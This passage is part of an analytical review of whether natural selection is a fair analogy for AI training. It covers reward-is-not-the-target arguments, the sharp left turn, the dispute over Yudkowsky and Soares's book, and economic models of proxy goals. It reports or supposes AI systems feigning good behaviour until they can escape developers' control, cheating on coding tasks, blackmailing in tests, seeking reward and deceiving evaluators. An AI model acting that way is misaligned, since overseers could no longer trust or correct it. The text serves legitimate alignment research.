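But the harmful gene would start spreading through the healthy group as soon as a few carriers moved in and bred. Whether selection between groups outweighs selection within them depends on how rarely the groups mix and how quickly failing groups disappear. TekhneMakre holds that nearly all the selection that shaped humans took place within the gene pool. Neither writer offers measurements to settle this.

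The disagreement affects whether humanity's huge population counts as a success. If the target is a gene's share relative to its competitors in the same population, average relative fitness is always 1, whether the population is growing or dying out, so humanity's growth is neither a success nor a failure. Cannell replies that the choice of measure makes no difference to him, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. That may be true, but his claim that humans are an enormous success still requires a measure that counts population size.

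### What individuals are trying to do

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre suggests asking whether an individual who left no offspring would have left some if they had tried. An animal that is eaten before it can breed fails despite its efforts, whereas a couple who could raise children and decide against it are aiming at something else. Cannell answers that the reason does not matter from an evolutionary perspective, since dying young and choosing not to reproduce both leave no copies. That is correct as an account of selection, but the argument about AI concerns what a system steers towards, and the reason for a failure is evidence about that.

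TekhneMakre also discounts humanity's large population as evidence for this view, because people would have acquired technology regardless of what they wanted. Technology gave them power, which brought more food, more survivors and therefore more copies of their DNA. To find out what people want for its own sake, we should look at what they do when they no longer need to do anything as a means to something else. The same applies to an AI, which may behave well only because it still needs its developers' cooperation.

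TekhneMakre expects human DNA to do badly once people have more power to choose and, like some others, hopes to end the era in which making copies of DNA matters. Cannell calls this argument circular because it uses one prediction of failure to support another, and says that only the historical record counts as evidence. TekhneMakre responds that the intentions people state and feel today are part of that record. A person's current wish not to spread their genes is good evidence about their goals, but weaker evidence about how many people there will be in a thousand years.

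TekhneMakre eventually stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the long-run future. TekhneMakre instead used the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that plans for another. The new term avoids one objection to the analogy without changing its main claim.

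Cannell's optimism has limits too. He thinks a large population will nearly always be better aligned than its worst members, so his comparison suits a future with many AI systems. He likens a first powerful system quickly taking over the world to one medieval person doing so by magic. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would score reasonably well on fitness, and says those odds would still mean a high risk of doom.

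Katja Grace reaches a similarly favourable conclusion by defining the target of selection even more broadly. She argues that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas that stay in people's minds, tools that are easy to copy and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She thinks humans may be doing astonishingly well by this standard because they have a decent chance of spreading to other stars and lasting a very long time, though she also sees a large chance that they will ruin that prospect.

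Her critics reply that a standard this broad is too easy to meet. Survival is useful for nearly any purpose, so agents with very different goals will all try to survive. AI developers would have little reason to worry if they only wanted systems that were good at surviving, but they want systems that do particular things for people.

### Social status as an evolved goal

Eli Tyre argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) that natural selection made many people pursue social status, a goal as abstract as fitness. He doesn't claim that they pursue fitness itself. The marks of high status vary widely between cultures and include money, technical skill, scientific citations and military success. Yet people everywhere learn to recognise them, and some spend decades seeking prestige in careers that would have made no sense to a hunter-gatherer.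 This drive seems to have survived the move to technological civilisation much better than the link between sex and children did.

Tyre later called this a "badly written post" and narrowed the claim. He had once accepted that selection could instil only desires tied closely to the senses, such as a liking for sugar, and so could not instil a desire for fitness itself. He offers status as a counterexample to that explanation and contrasts it with male sexual preferences. Men find certain visible features attractive because these used to indicate fertility, and learning that a particular woman is infertile does not make her less attractive. Nobody could list such features for status, since people work hard for prestige even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. He adds that none of this shows that evolution succeeded in aligning people, or that aligning AI is easy.

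Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's reward system might work, explains status-seeking without assuming an inborn concept of status. A boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner, without anything in his mind connecting the two. An observer can call both status-seeking. Byrnes attributes both to "Approval Reward", an innate reward that a person gets when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about them. Disapproval has the opposite effect.

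Byrnes thinks this reward begins with people who are physically present, since the brain needs sensory signals to learn from. It then spreads to similar situations, such as praise online, and to imagining that someone would be impressed. The brain can make the connection because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the concept of being happy. Different groups admire different things, so the same reward leads one teenager to skateboarding and another to mathematics. Other people's reactions therefore shape much of what a person wants. The brain circuit Byrnes proposes for this is hypothetical.

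Byrnes argues that the method would not work for fitness because it relies on features peculiar to social life. A smile arrives within seconds of the behaviour that caused it, and the brain already has a concept of happiness to apply to other people. People get no comparable feedback about how many copies of their genes will exist after they die. If Byrnes is right, Tyre has found an exception to the rule that selection can instil only sensory desires, but selection could not instil a desire for fitness the same way.

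Another difficulty is that we may have defined status by looking at what people already pursue. Tyre raised this worry in a footnote, comparing it to drawing a target around where an arrow landed. A later reviewer develops the worry, arguing that human genes cause people to seek certain things and that we then form a concept that covers them. With different genes, people would have sought other things, and we would have called those status. Grooming is a mark of rank among some primates, but learning this did not make the reviewer want to be groomed. "Human status" therefore fits human desires much more closely than status in general would. The reviewer suggests that the concept and the desires evolved together.

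Another commenter separates several things that "having a goal" can mean. A person may be motivated by their picture of the world and not just by immediate sensations, and may make explicit plans that last for years. Status-seekers clearly do both, but so do people planning a family. A stronger claim is that all of someone's efforts in some area serve a single purpose. An even stronger claim is that this purpose matches a target someone could specify without first observing what people want. Biological theory specifies inclusive fitness this way, though with the difficulties Birch describes. Nobody has specified status this way, so nobody can check how accurately people aim at it.

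The last of these matters most to an AI developer, who has to choose a goal before training and then get the system to adopt that goal. Finding a coherent goal in the finished system and naming it is much easier.

### Telling retained drives from a missed target

An agent can keep its drives and still miss the target. A commenter on Sotala's essay regards the corner-seeking mouse as highly consistent, since it kept doing exactly what training had reinforced, but it failed to get the cheese. So even if people have kept their ancestors' drives, that isn't evidence against the claim that those drives have stopped serving fitness.

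It is also unsurprising that people kept these drives. Another reader of Sotala's essay says that people still have the two eyes selection gave them, and asks what observation could prove his account wrong. Genes change slowly compared with technology, so any drive with a strong genetic basis should still be there. Sotala's account becomes testable once it includes a claim about how people weigh their drives. If an evolved rule makes people want fewer children when children are a burden and more when they are an asset, then family sizes in rich countries should follow those conditions as they did among foragers and farmers. If family sizes fall well below what the old pattern would predict, the retained drives alone do not explain the change.

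To show that people care about fitness itself, we would need cases where satisfying a familiar drive and increasing fitness require different choices, and where people understand the difference and are able to act on it. Sperm donation is one such case, and Soares's question about children without DNA is another. Byrnes mentions a possible case involving status, in which everyone becomes addicted to flattering digital companions. If people neglected their standing with other humans for such companions, that would show they had wanted the feeling of approval, for which status was a proxy. If they lost interest on realising that a machine's admiration brought them no standing, they would fit Tyre's description better.

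Even these tests would not fully settle the dispute. A commenter on Cannell's essay describes two possible worlds. In World A, human drives serve fitness only while conditions resemble the ancestral ones and people have limited power. In World B, they still serve it after much larger changes. Today's population is compatible with both. The commenter believes we live in World A, citing low birth rates in rich countries and the many acquaintances who would like to leave biology behind, but admits that these acquaintances may not be typical.

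The commenter's best guess is that, if AI goes well for people, the future will contain about 1% of what it would if everything in it served the spread of genes. The commenter would call that a failure by evolution, but Cannell reserves the word "failure" for extinction or something close to it.

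## The view that evolution is the wrong comparison for training

Sotala and Cannell accept the comparison between evolution and training, and their arguments concern how humans turned out. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner reject the comparison. Evolution adjusted a genome, which builds a brain that then learns from experience, whereas training adjusts the network directly. Pope and Turner argue that the closest human parallel to training, if there is one, is the learning a person does within a lifetime.

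### A learner inside a slower process

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes evolution as one optimisation process wrapped around another. Selection changes the genome slightly each generation. Within each generation, brains learn from their own signals, such as reward and errors in predicting the next sensory input. None of these signals measures inclusive fitness, and selection cannot intervene when an animal learns something that will leave it with fewer descendants. Pope thinks this arrangement predictably produces a near-total mismatch between human values and fitness. AI developers do not use this arrangement, so he thinks the mismatch is no evidence about what their training will produce.

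He also rejects the idea that people were trained in ancestral conditions and now act in modern ones, because nobody alive learned anything in the ancestral environment. A forager and an office worker have brains of similar design that learned from different data, so in machine-learning terms they are separate training runs. To show that a trained system behaves differently after a distribution shift, we would need to observe the same system under both conditions.

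This argument works better for learned values than for inborn ones. The liking for sweetness comes largely from the genome, so a trait selected in one environment does operate in another. But that liking is more like a reward function than a trained mind, so the equivalent mistake in AI would be for a developer to reuse a reward function outside the setting they wrote it for.

Steven Byrnes compares two analogies between machine learning and biology. In the first, training corresponds to evolution, and whatever the finished network learns while running corresponds to learning within a lifetime. In the second, training itself corresponds to learning within a lifetime, the programmers' code corresponds to the genome, and their trial and error with that code corresponds to evolution.

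### What each difference would change

The difference in what gets adjusted matters most for how predictable the learned goals are. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that the genome holds very little information compared with the brain, and none of what the organism learns, so selection influences motives only coarsely. They compare selection to training an algorithm that then trains a network. We would expect that network's quirks to be hard to predict from the objective used to train the algorithm. Gradient descent adjusts every weight, so they expect behaviour to follow the training data much more closely. As a human example, they say that a child raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will almost certainly come to agree.

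Direct access to the weights does not determine which goal the network learns, though. The algorithm that trained the corner-seeking mouse could change anything in its network, but almost nothing in the training data favored going to the cheese over going to the corner. Adjusting the network directly helps only when the training data distinguish between two goals.

Selection and training also differ in how much information each step carries. A generation of selection registers only which gene variants left more copies. In text prediction, a model gets a correction for every piece of text it tries to predict, thousands of them in a long document. Reinforcement learning can be much sparser. If the model passes a task with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail mark carries on average

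$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when the model passes half the time, and about 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. Dense supervision is a good reason to expect tighter control than evolution had, but the advantage shrinks as developers rely more on a single reward at the end of a long task.

Pope's own essay is mainly about a third difference, that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection makes one. Human culture began to pass some of this learning on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genes. The inputs are guesses, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. He thinks this explains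 humanity's sudden rise without assuming that intelligence generally tends to leap ahead.

To repeat what happened in evolution, developers would have to give an inner learner about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, leave it unsupervised, and keep deleting what it learned. Pope says nobody would do this even if they cared only about capabilities. The closest method he mentions, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation.

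If Pope is right, evolution is no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. This bears on the sharp left turn, Soares's prediction that capabilities will outrun alignment, but is little evidence about which goals an AI will have. Pope accepts that progress could still be fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out their own training data. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to experiment on. He considers the second riskier, because models get their values mostly from data, and training each model on the output of earlier ones could have unpredictable long-run effects.

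He expects alignment techniques to survive such jumps. As evidence, he lists eight techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better optimisers and ways of using less memory, and predicts that ordinary engineering could make any of the techniques work with any of the advances. He urges people to test this but reports no tests of his own. The advances are also mostly modest, so even good results would be weak evidence about a large jump. A version of the old bottleneck may also remain, because a chatbot loses what it picks up in a conversation unless something stores it. A good way of passing this on could speed up progress, though probably by far less than culture did for humans.

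Developers can also watch a system and revise it. Someone who sees the mouse running to empty corners can add mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which evolution could never do on purpose. This could correct many errors before they matter, if someone notices them and the correction changes the goal as well as the behaviour in the new mazes.

Finally, a model may have a concept of what it is being trained to pursue, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model has read about human ethics before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could attach motivation to a concept like "what would help this person". But it has also read about how developers score models, so it could come to aim at the score instead.

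### Reward as an update signal

Turner's best-known contribution is the thesis that reward is not the optimisation target. He is writing about policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In a simple version, the weights $\theta$ change after an episode by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $A_t$ measures how much better things went after action $a_t$ than expected. Reward enters only through $A_t$, which decides how strongly to reinforce what the policy just did. Nothing in the formula gives the policy a wish for reward.

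His example is eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". Those thoughts are about pizza and friends, so the person comes to care about them. Someone who had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would have that thought strengthened instead, and could gradually come to live for reward.

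Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He predicts that trained agents mostly won't be reward optimisers. Suppose a developer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin. The robot's computations at those moments are probably about rubbish, so pressing the button reinforces those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about button presses, and less rubbish would end up in bins. Turner does expect trained agents to have some weaker desire for reward alongside their other desires, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

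People often reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for inclusive fitness and did not produce fitness maximisers. This is consistent with Pope's refusal to learn anything from evolution, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that want it, even if the counterexample comes from a process unlike training.

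Some theorems guarantee a reward-maximising policy, but they assume the agent explores more thoroughly than Turner thinks any real agent could, because one that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that the thesis fails even for the algorithms Turner had in mind, because of meta-learning. A network trained on many tasks can acquire a learning procedure. To do well at an unfamiliar task, it may need to track which actions bring reward and choose accordingly, which starts to look like seeking reward. Another critic says the thesis covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that reward is the target for people and language models.

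Turner partly revised his view in 2025. He wrote that he had not understood how pretraining on text would let a model have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts. He still proposes the same mechanism, but its prediction now depends on what a model is computing when the reward arrives. Experiments on trained models have begun to address this question.

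### People do not maximise their own reward either

The learned goal can also differ from the training signal in Pope and Turner's preferred comparison. Many people know that a drug would be intensely rewarding but refuse it, because they care about their families or their work and can foresee what addiction would do to them. The brain's reward signal trained these people, but they do not try to maximise it.

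The gap between what people pursue and reward is smaller than the gap between what they pursue and fitness. Turner himself thinks that most people, given a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. The gap with reward is also harder to measure, because researchers disagree about what reward is in a human being. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx says the concept has to meet two conflicting demands. Reward has to be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that drive learning, and it also has to be something the agent is trying to achieve. If no single thing meets both demands, then whether people fail to maximise their reward depends partly on which of the two we call reward.

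Whether developers should worry about such a gap depends on what the agent learns to care about instead. A robot that cares about clean rooms and ignores its reward button does what its owner wanted, even though it doesn't pursue its training objective. Turner therefore advises developers to ask which computations their rewards will strengthen, rather than look for an objective that is safe to maximise. Yudkowsky also denies that training puts its objective into the agent, but he expects the result to be fatal. They disagree about whether anyone can steer training well enough to prevent that.

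Human upbringing is only modest evidence that developers can train an AI to have the values they intend. A child who absorbs a norm against moneylending has inborn drives that nobody had to design. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, the child learns norms partly because pleasing others is itself rewarding. An AI might have no equivalent, and could then learn something else from the same lessons, such as when to voice disapproval of moneylending. Pope himself says that human learning within a lifetime may not be very informative, only more informative than evolution, which he considers an extremely low bar.

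### When the mechanism can be studied directly

Evolution seemed more useful as a guide when nobody had a general-purpose AI to examine. *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024) asks whether it is still useful, in a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir offers human evolution as empirical evidence. Simplicia, who had hoped for evidence about AI, answers that researchers now understand a good deal about the actual training process. For example, very deep networks are hard to train because their gradients change erratically, and connections that skip layers help by creating shorter, steadier paths. Doomimir replies that researchers can use such knowledge to train networks more efficiently, but can't tell from it what program the training has built.

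Arithmetic is a stronger example for this view. Researchers trained a network on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), examined its internals, and confirmed that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition. Doomimir accepts that training can work like this. If you searched for the shortest program that does modular arithmetic correctly on numbers up to $10^{100}$, he would expect it to work on larger numbers too. But he says that whether a solution carries over to new cases depends on the task, the test and the search method, and that the one natural selection found did not carry over to modern life.

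Simplicia agrees with all of this. She never believed that training always instils its own objective. She thinks people can learn which combinations of data and search method lead to which goals, and choose accordingly. I find her hard to fault, because the example of evolution can refute a universal rule but can't show how often that rule fails for networks trained by gradient descent.

Selective breeding is a closer parallel to training than natural selection is in one respect, because somebody chooses the outcome. Simplicia points to loyal dogs and expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well would stay roughly loyal. Doomimir gives examples of breeding that went wrong. Breeders who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae, and breeders who selected the hens that laid most in each coop got hens that bullied their neighbours into laying less. Simplicia thinks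 a breeder who had considered the selection pressure carefully could have predicted these results, though that is easier to believe in hindsight. A separate objection is that breeding has no equivalent of the final change in circumstances, when an AI system gains the option of running the world. No AI system that developers have tested has had that option either.

Direct evidence is hard to get for that situation, which is also where Doomimir relies most heavily on the analogy. He says a model trained to seem good will naturally seem good. Simplicia replies that aliens studying ancestral humans could have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees, and adds that the same aliens would predict that language models will care about things we have no words for.

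Doomimir and Simplicia also disagree about how exact an AI's goals need to be. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires specifying 100 bits, or picking out about one in $10^{30}$ possibilities, and says current methods might supply a few bits. Simplicia suspects that an approximation would preserve much of the value. The case for catastrophe depends on how many bits are needed, and human evolution has no bearing on that number.

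### The dispute over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares's book revived the argument from evolution for a wider audience. William MacAskill grants that the analogy gives lay readers the gist of how training works, and that it shows a trained system won't automatically do what it was trained for in new conditions. He denies that it shows how hard alignment is, because developers are trying to make models pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution involved no such effort to make creatures pursue fitness. Developers can test a model in many environments, including ones chosen to make it fail, shape it in finer detail than evolution could shape creatures, and partly inspect its internals. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection favored.

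The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen replies that MacAskill has misread the chapter. On Gillen's reading, the analogy supports only the claim that training environments shape preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. The book adds that some of these complications are hard to spot or patch, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Gillen takes the analogy to be about a single training run, while MacAskill's list covers the whole process of developing an AI.

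One of his critics doubts that many readers would take the book so narrowly, and says that if it does mean a single run, it needs to explain what happens once developers can look at the results and adjust. Gillen's version is the better argument, but it relies mostly on the claims about spotting and patching rather than on evolution. Those claims are about AI, so evidence about AI can count for or against them.

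*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025) restates the case without appealing to evolution. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives whose combined effect is success in training. Current models, he says, show signs of such conflicting drives, and developers' fixes tend to hide the symptoms, as when a model's safeguards fail once a user switches to Portuguese. He agrees that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but thinks they are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to superintelligence.

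In a comment under Bensinger's reply, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that the fixes won't be enough, especially if somewhat weaker AIs help with the work. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 1% to 10%, which he considers far too high, but which is far below the near-certainty in the book's title. The comparison with evolution cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how well particular fixes will hold up.

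Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, are harsher critics. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of evidence, and that a theory cannot be tested if it only makes predictions about future superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do list worrying behaviour by existing models, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail and cheat, so this behaviour fits human-like drives better than alien ones.

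That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a model that cheats in a human way has still failed to learn what its developers wanted. The charge of untestability also applies more to the book's forecast about superintelligence than to Bensinger's restatement, because researchers can check whether a fix made in English holds in Portuguese and whether the underlying drive remains.

The table sets out how far each comparison supports the main conclusions people draw from it.

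| Conclusion | If training is like evolution | If training is like learning within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| A learned goal can differ from the training objective | Survives: people knowingly use contraception | Survives: people refuse drugs they know would be rewarding |
| The agent will not care about the objective at all | Weakened: our ancestors had no concept of fitness, but a language model can have one of reward | Does not survive: people care about pleasure, among other things |
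| Developers cannot predict the learned goal | Partly survives: selection shapes motives only through genes | Weakened: upbringing predicts many values, given human inborn drives |
| Good behaviour will break down in new conditions | Partly survives: inborn tastes carried over, but modern people learned from modern data | Open: the evidence has to come from one learner in both conditions |
| Capabilities will jump suddenly | Survives only if AI has a bottleneck like the loss of learning at death | Does not follow, though AI research by AI could still speed progress up |
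| The mismatch will be catastrophic | Does not follow without further premises | Does not follow without further premises |

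## When selection would favour agents that care about fitness itself

Neither side in the dispute over evolution and training claims that selection can produce only proxy goals. Yudkowsky suggested that another billion years of selection might produce creatures that want fitness. Economists and AI researchers have asked what conditions this would require. Their answers are more useful than a guess about timescales, because we can compare those conditions with how developers train models.

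### Letting selection run for longer

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, imagines freezing human technology at its present level and letting natural selection act on people for a vastly longer time. The people who came to dominate the population might value inclusive fitness for its own sake. They might instead value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, and never think about fitness. Or they might have some long-term project and spread their genes because this gives their values more power later on.

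All of these people would have large families, so we could tell them apart only when circumstances changed. People who simply want many children might be glad to adopt. People who value fitness would see no point in adopting a stranger's child, who carries none of their genes. People with a long-term project would lose interest in big families if recruiting adults served the project better. Yudkowsky writes, in his essay on Read the Sequences, that grandmothers who really cared about fitness would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once illness made them a net drain on resources.

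Carlsmith makes no firm prediction. People already want children and a flourishing family line, so selection would need to change their values only slightly to produce a very good proxy for fitness. But a small change can turn modest, short-term values into ambitious, long-term ones. He finds it plausible that ideological groups with long horizons would eventually win, and says that many of the groups that now come closest to maximising reproduction seem to be like this.

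He also lists reasons why the thought experiment may be a poor guide to AI. As Pope also points out, selection reaches values only through the genome. Culture accumulates, and ideas compete to spread, which affects who has children. An AI with its own plans would play along largely for the chance to escape its developers' control, and people have no clear equivalent of that chance. To bring the case closer to machine learning, Carlsmith would have selection act directly on whole brains that already contain the concept of inclusive fitness. Ideally, selection would have acted directly on brains from the start, since people might then have had quite different values by the time they discovered evolution.

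A rough calculation shows how much sooner a close proxy for fitness could spread if it starts out more common than the desire for fitness itself. Suppose that wanting many children passes faithfully from parent to child, and that people with this desire have 10% more surviving children than everyone else. If 5% of people have the desire now, half the population will have it after 31 generations, or about 900 years. If one person in a thousand wants inclusive fitness itself, with the same advantage, reaching half takes 72 generations, or about 2,000 years.

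By then, however, people who want fitness itself are competing with people who want many children, so wanting fitness helps only in the unusual situations where the two desires lead to different choices. If that advantage is 1%, the desire for fitness takes about 700 generations, or 20,000 years, to spread from one in a thousand people to half the population. These percentages are invented, but whatever their values, selection for replacing a proxy gets weaker as the proxy works better.

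### What an agent would need to know

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people care about anything other than successful descendants. They answer with a model of a single decision, in which an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as eating some food. The agent succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. It does not know these probabilities, but it forms estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ from noisy clues.

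Success is worth 1 to the agent. Accepting the option may also be worth something in itself, whatever happens afterwards, and the model calls this amount $y$. The agent therefore accepts when

$$y + \hat p - \hat q > 0$$

An agent with $y = 0$ cares only about success. It eats because it thinks eating will help it survive, and the taste of the food means nothing to it. Selection favours whichever value of $y$ makes success most likely, and that value satisfies

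$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p - q \;\big|\; \hat p - \hat q = -y\,\big] = 0$$

This means the agent should be indifferent exactly when the two choices are actually equally good on average. If the agent reads its clues correctly, the best value of $y$ is zero, and an agent that cares only about success does better than one that also enjoys eating. If it misreads them, some liking or distaste for eating itself will nearly always help.

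One of their examples makes the difference concrete. Accepting succeeds with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. Rejecting always succeeds one time in three, but the agent's clue about this is pure noise. Working the example through gives these success rates:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cares only about success and relies on the noisy clue | 50.0% |
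| Relies on the same clue, but also likes accepting ($y = 1/3$) | 52.5% |
| Cares only about success and knows that rejecting succeeds one time in three | 55.6% |

The agent in the top row overestimates the chance of rejection, so it passes up too many good options. Liking the act itself recovers part of the loss, and knowing the true odds recovers all of it. Selection would therefore favour agents that care only about success if it could also give them accurate knowledge of the odds.

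Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection mostly can't build in the knowledge an agent would need to pursue fitness itself. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and if carrots help, the liking spreads. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. Likewise, selection can easily strengthen the desire for sex, but it could hardly produce a creature born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time.

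An individual also cannot learn such facts from experience, because nobody lives long enough to find out that many generations of plenty may still end in famine. The economist Arthur Robson, whose work Samuelson and Swinkels cite, describes this as a small-sample problem. An agent that learned only from how many descendants it had would have too few results to go on.

We can work out how severe the problem is. Suppose a parent wants to know whether a certain infant diet raises child survival from 50% to 55%. A study with the usual standards (5% significance, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need this many children on each diet:

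$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

A parent with six children could put three on each diet. Even if all three on one diet survived and all three on the other died, an exact test would give a p-value of 10%, too high to count as significant.

Our ancestors could choose between two diets without statistically significant evidence, by continuing with whichever seemed to work. With three children on each diet and a coin toss to settle ties, a parent using this method picks the better diet only about 55% of the time, by which time all six have been born and fed. Robson's solution is for agents to care about something more immediate, such as getting certain nutrients, so that every meal provides evidence.

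The model also predicts which proxies an agent should have. An act needs its own reward only to the extent that the agent fails to understand the act's consequences. Courtship need not be enjoyable in itself if the agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. By contrast, Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking because they are unlikely to have good information in favour of not blinking. A creature that understood more of the world would therefore need fewer proxies.

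The model's main application is temptation. A person may be content to leave cashews in the pantry but unable to resist them on the coffee table. Under the model, this pattern could have served fitness. Ancestral hunters probably had fairly good information about the dangers of a particular hunt, but worse information about whether they could safely skip a meal. If their desire to eat grew stronger once food was within reach, they could rely on their own judgement when deciding whether to hunt, but would tend to eat available food even when they judged that they could skip the meal. Feeling torn over the cashews is therefore not in itself evidence that human drives have stopped serving fitness in a world of cheap snacks.

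Felt reward is also limited in what it can measure. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007) treat happiness as a measuring instrument with a limited range that cannot register very small differences. If the scale had to run from dying childless to raising a dozen children, one good meal would barely change the reading. In their model, selection therefore favours happiness that measures success against a moving benchmark, such as a person's own recent results. The update rule for reinforcement learning similarly compares a result with what was expected. But a reward of this kind shows only whether things are going better than usual, so it is a poor measure of overall fitness.

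A moving benchmark creates another difficulty, because someone who foresees that the pleasure will fade has less reason to work for it. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that evolution may have reduced this problem by separating the value that guides a choice from the pleasure that follows. This would explain why people routinely expect more satisfaction from their choices than they get.

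All of these models leave out how other people respond to what an agent wants, and those responses can change which preferences succeed. The models do explain why a creature guided only by its own experience would do badly if it cared about fitness alone. They don't imply that selection would favour caring about proxies in an agent that knows accurately what leads to success.

### Which measure of fitness matters

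Even a well-informed agent can fail by caring about the wrong measure. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) studies a population in which each individual makes one choice, reproduces and dies, and offspring behave as their parents did. If one choice pays off more often than the other, an individual that wants as many offspring as possible should always make that choice. But if the outcome is the same for everybody, a population whose members all choose this way can die out.

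Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use an example in which one action pays in 80% of generations and the other in the remaining 20%. Suppose that individuals who chose correctly have three offspring and the rest have none. If a share $f$ of a lineage takes the more reliable action, the lineage triples that share in a good generation and triples the share $1-f$ in a bad one. Over many generations its size grows by an average factor of

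$$3\, f^{\,0.8}\,(1-f)^{\,0.2}$$

per generation.

| Share taking the more reliable action | How often each member succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 times |
| 80% | 68% | 1.82 times |
| 95% | 77% | 1.58 times |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction, after five generations on average |

The lineage that splits 80/20 grows fastest, although its members succeed only 68% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). Growth multiplies across generations, so a single generation with no offspring ends a lineage, and even smaller swings slow its growth. Brennan and Lo point out that a lineage with two offspring each in one generation and four each in the next grows eightfold, while one with three each time grows ninefold, even though both average three.

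If each individual faced its own separate risk, the conflict would disappear. In any generation about 80% of those taking the more reliable action would succeed, so a lineage that always took it would grow fastest. Brennan and colleagues calculate that when the outcome is shared in half of all generations and separate in the rest, a lineage does best if 88% of its members take the more reliable action.

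Whether selection in this model works against caring about fitness depends on how we measure fitness. Suppose an individual cares about its expected share of the next generation instead of its expected number of young. If 80% of the others take the more reliable action, joining them brings 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the average number of young in 80% of generations and none in the rest. Taking the other action brings 1/0.2 = 5 times the average in the remaining 20%. Both actions average 1, so this individual has no reason to leave the mixture. Selection in the model is therefore compatible with agents that care about relative fitness, but it is also compatible with agents that follow a weighted coin and care about nothing, since Brennan and Lo say their results do not even require a nervous system.

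Copies of an AI model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so they can all fail together. Brennan and colleagues consider copies that must sometimes choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. A test environment that rewards only finished tasks favours copies that always put the task first. If those copies then move to a setting that sometimes rewards following the rule instead, the whole lineage disappears the first time that happens.

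Developers rarely withdraw every copy of a model after one bad decision, and when customers judge their own copies separately, the copies no longer share the same risks. The example fits best when a single scandal could end a product.

The right measure changes again if AI systems design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that long-run success then depends on how well an AI's descendants design further descendants. If an AI produces four successors and every later AI in its line produces only one, the line will have four members after ten generations, while a line that doubles each generation will have 1,024.

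More selection doesn't guarantee higher fitness in this model either, and without further assumptions fitness can fall towards zero. Fitness does reach its highest attainable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy of itself, presumably because good designs then aren't lost in later redesigns. But if real usefulness and deceiving the evaluators both add to fitness, the AIs evolve both, so selection can maximise fitness and still produce systems that their makers would not want.

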